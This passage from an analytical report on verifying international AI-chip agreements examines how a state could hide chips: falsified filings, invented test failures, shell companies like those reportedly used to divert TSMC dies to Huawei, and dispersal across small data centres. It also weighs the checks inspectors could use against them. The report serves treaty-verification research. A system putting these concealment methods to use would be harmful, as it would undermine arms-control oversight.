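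| Foreign equipment and memory sales | Suppliers abroad | Shell companies, resale, old stockpiles |
| Energy use | Utilities, often under the state | False meter readings, private generators |
| Satellite images | Outsiders | Small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors, with the state's consent | Delays, hidden rooms, tampering with instruments |

A state could order a company to falsify its filings, which look authoritative because investors and auditors read them. Epoch AI's count of Cambricon's chips relies on the company's annual report. If a company in Cambricon's position understated both its units and its revenue by 10%, the average price would look normal and the estimate would be 10% too low. Nothing suggests that Cambricon has done this.

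Foreign suppliers' records are harder to alter. These suppliers include the three makers of high-bandwidth memory and the Dutch company ASML, which according to Koopmanschap and Barten is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. The memory makers' unit counts would be much more useful than their revenue, because uncertainty in memory prices alone would hide a 10% shift. Equipment sales give an upper limit on capacity but do not show how many hours a machine runs. Both checks become less useful as a state builds up its own suppliers.

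Power records depend on the cooperation of utilities, which the state may own. Even accurate records can leave it unclear what is using the power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States.

Satellites can observe sites without the state's permission, but they work best on large ones. One classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of its building, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

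Finding a data centre is also easier than counting its chips. Epoch AI's estimates for individual data centres generally have an 80% interval that extends by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which implies a standard deviation of about 32%. Inspectors relying on a single estimate would detect a 10% understatement only about 9% of the time, barely more often than they would wrongly accuse an honest state. Averaging the estimates for 16 equally large sites would reduce the standard deviation to 8% if the errors were independent. But Epoch AI uses similar methods at every site, so the errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation could never fall below 10%, and the chance of detection would stay below about 26% however many sites the inspectors added. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI has located facilities housing only 15% of the world's AI chips.

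Inspectors at the foundry could measure output more directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a plant has the capacity it claims and makes nothing without authorisation. An inventory audit could expose the invented test failures, because the state would have to show inspectors 200,000 packages that do not work.

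States may refuse to let foreigners inside their most advanced plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a compromise from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a former missile plant but could not enter the plant. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so they would be easier to smuggle past such a check.

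*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends that inspectors visit data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. It also suggests combining satellite images, news reports and social media posts with inspections of suspect sites. A state that can delay those inspections may have time to move the chips, which are easier to relocate than a foundry.

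### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Processor dies made by TSMC reached Huawei, even though US export rules barred Huawei from buying them. The case shows that a large number of dies can reach an owner that the supplier's records do not name. It was not a treaty violation, because no treaty on AI chips existed and TSMC had no duty to declare its output to inspectors.

The Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had reportedly ordered a matching chip, and informed the US and Taiwan. Heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reported that Sophgo denies acting as an intermediary.

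The number of dies is less certain than the fact that some reached Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million. CSIS wrote that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain them. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) covers the same CSIS report, so it is not a second source for the number. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the total at more than 2.9 million.

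Both figures are minimums, so they do not contradict each other. But they differ by 900,000 dies, enough for 450,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each. At Epoch AI's rating, that is about 350,000 H100-equivalents, a large uncertainty in an estimate of one country's stock.

If these accounts are right, TSMC recorded the correct number of dies but under the wrong customer, so nobody had to falsify its production figures. An estimate of the world stock based on TSMC's output would have included these dies, but an estimate of China's stock based on the output of Chinese foundries would have missed them. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them.

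Stockpiled components make it harder to tell when the gap arose. TrendForce reported CSIS's finding that Huawei had also stored enough high-bandwidth memory for more than a year of production. A country could enter an agreement with few finished chips but enough dies and memory to make a million more. Its first declaration would therefore have to include components as well as chips, and inspectors could not check that declaration using production records that begin on the day of entry.

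Physical evidence exposed the diversion of TSMC dies to Huawei. A single teardown could prove that one die had been diverted, but not how many others had. Inspectors would need to take apart a random sample of a country's chips to estimate the share that came from abroad. A state that chose which chips to hand over could bias that sample too.

### How hard it is to keep many records consistent

One objection is that no state could keep up such a falsification for long. The foundry, the packager, the memory maker and the buyers would all have to change their records by matching amounts every quarter, and any engineer or accountant could expose them. This argument gets stronger as more firms take part. If each firm independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking the truth, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 40% with five firms and 99% with fifty.

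Very few firms make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this makes production easy to monitor, since inspectors have only a handful of plants to watch. But it also makes production easier for a state to control. A domestic supply chain could consist of one foundry, one packager and one memory maker, all answering to the same ministry. Leaks would not be independent either, because a state that harshly punishes the first whistleblower discourages the rest.

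The falsification may also require fewer people than the objection assumes. A state that invents test failures mainly needs the cooperation of the people who run the final test. In the Huawei case, TSMC's staff did not have to know who the real customer was. The reported 2 million dies suggest that a small group can mislead a large and careful company for some time, although the eventual discovery supports the objection.

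A party hiding chips must also find somewhere to put them. If each of the 200,000 missing chips is equivalent to one H100, running them takes about 200 megawatts, though chips in storage need no power. A single 200-megawatt site would be hard to conceal. Twenty sites of 10 megawatts would be near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, and two hundred sites of 1 megawatt would mostly look like ordinary commercial buildings. The smaller sites would involve more people in total, but each would employ few staff and leave few traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers are getting better at training AI across many small clusters, which makes dispersal more practical.

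The objection is strongest when the supply chain crosses borders. If the state buys its memory from South Korea, the seller's records will show 1.6 million more stacks than the state declares, and the state cannot alter those records. It would have to explain the difference with false yields, which an inventory audit can test. A state that makes its own wafers, packages and memory faces no such check. The difficulty of coordination is still a reason to expect leaks from such a state eventually, but it does not justify setting B at zero.

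Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit of a million hidden chips is also vulnerable, because it starts from the number of chips produced. Any chips a state keeps out of the production figures would be in addition to the million.
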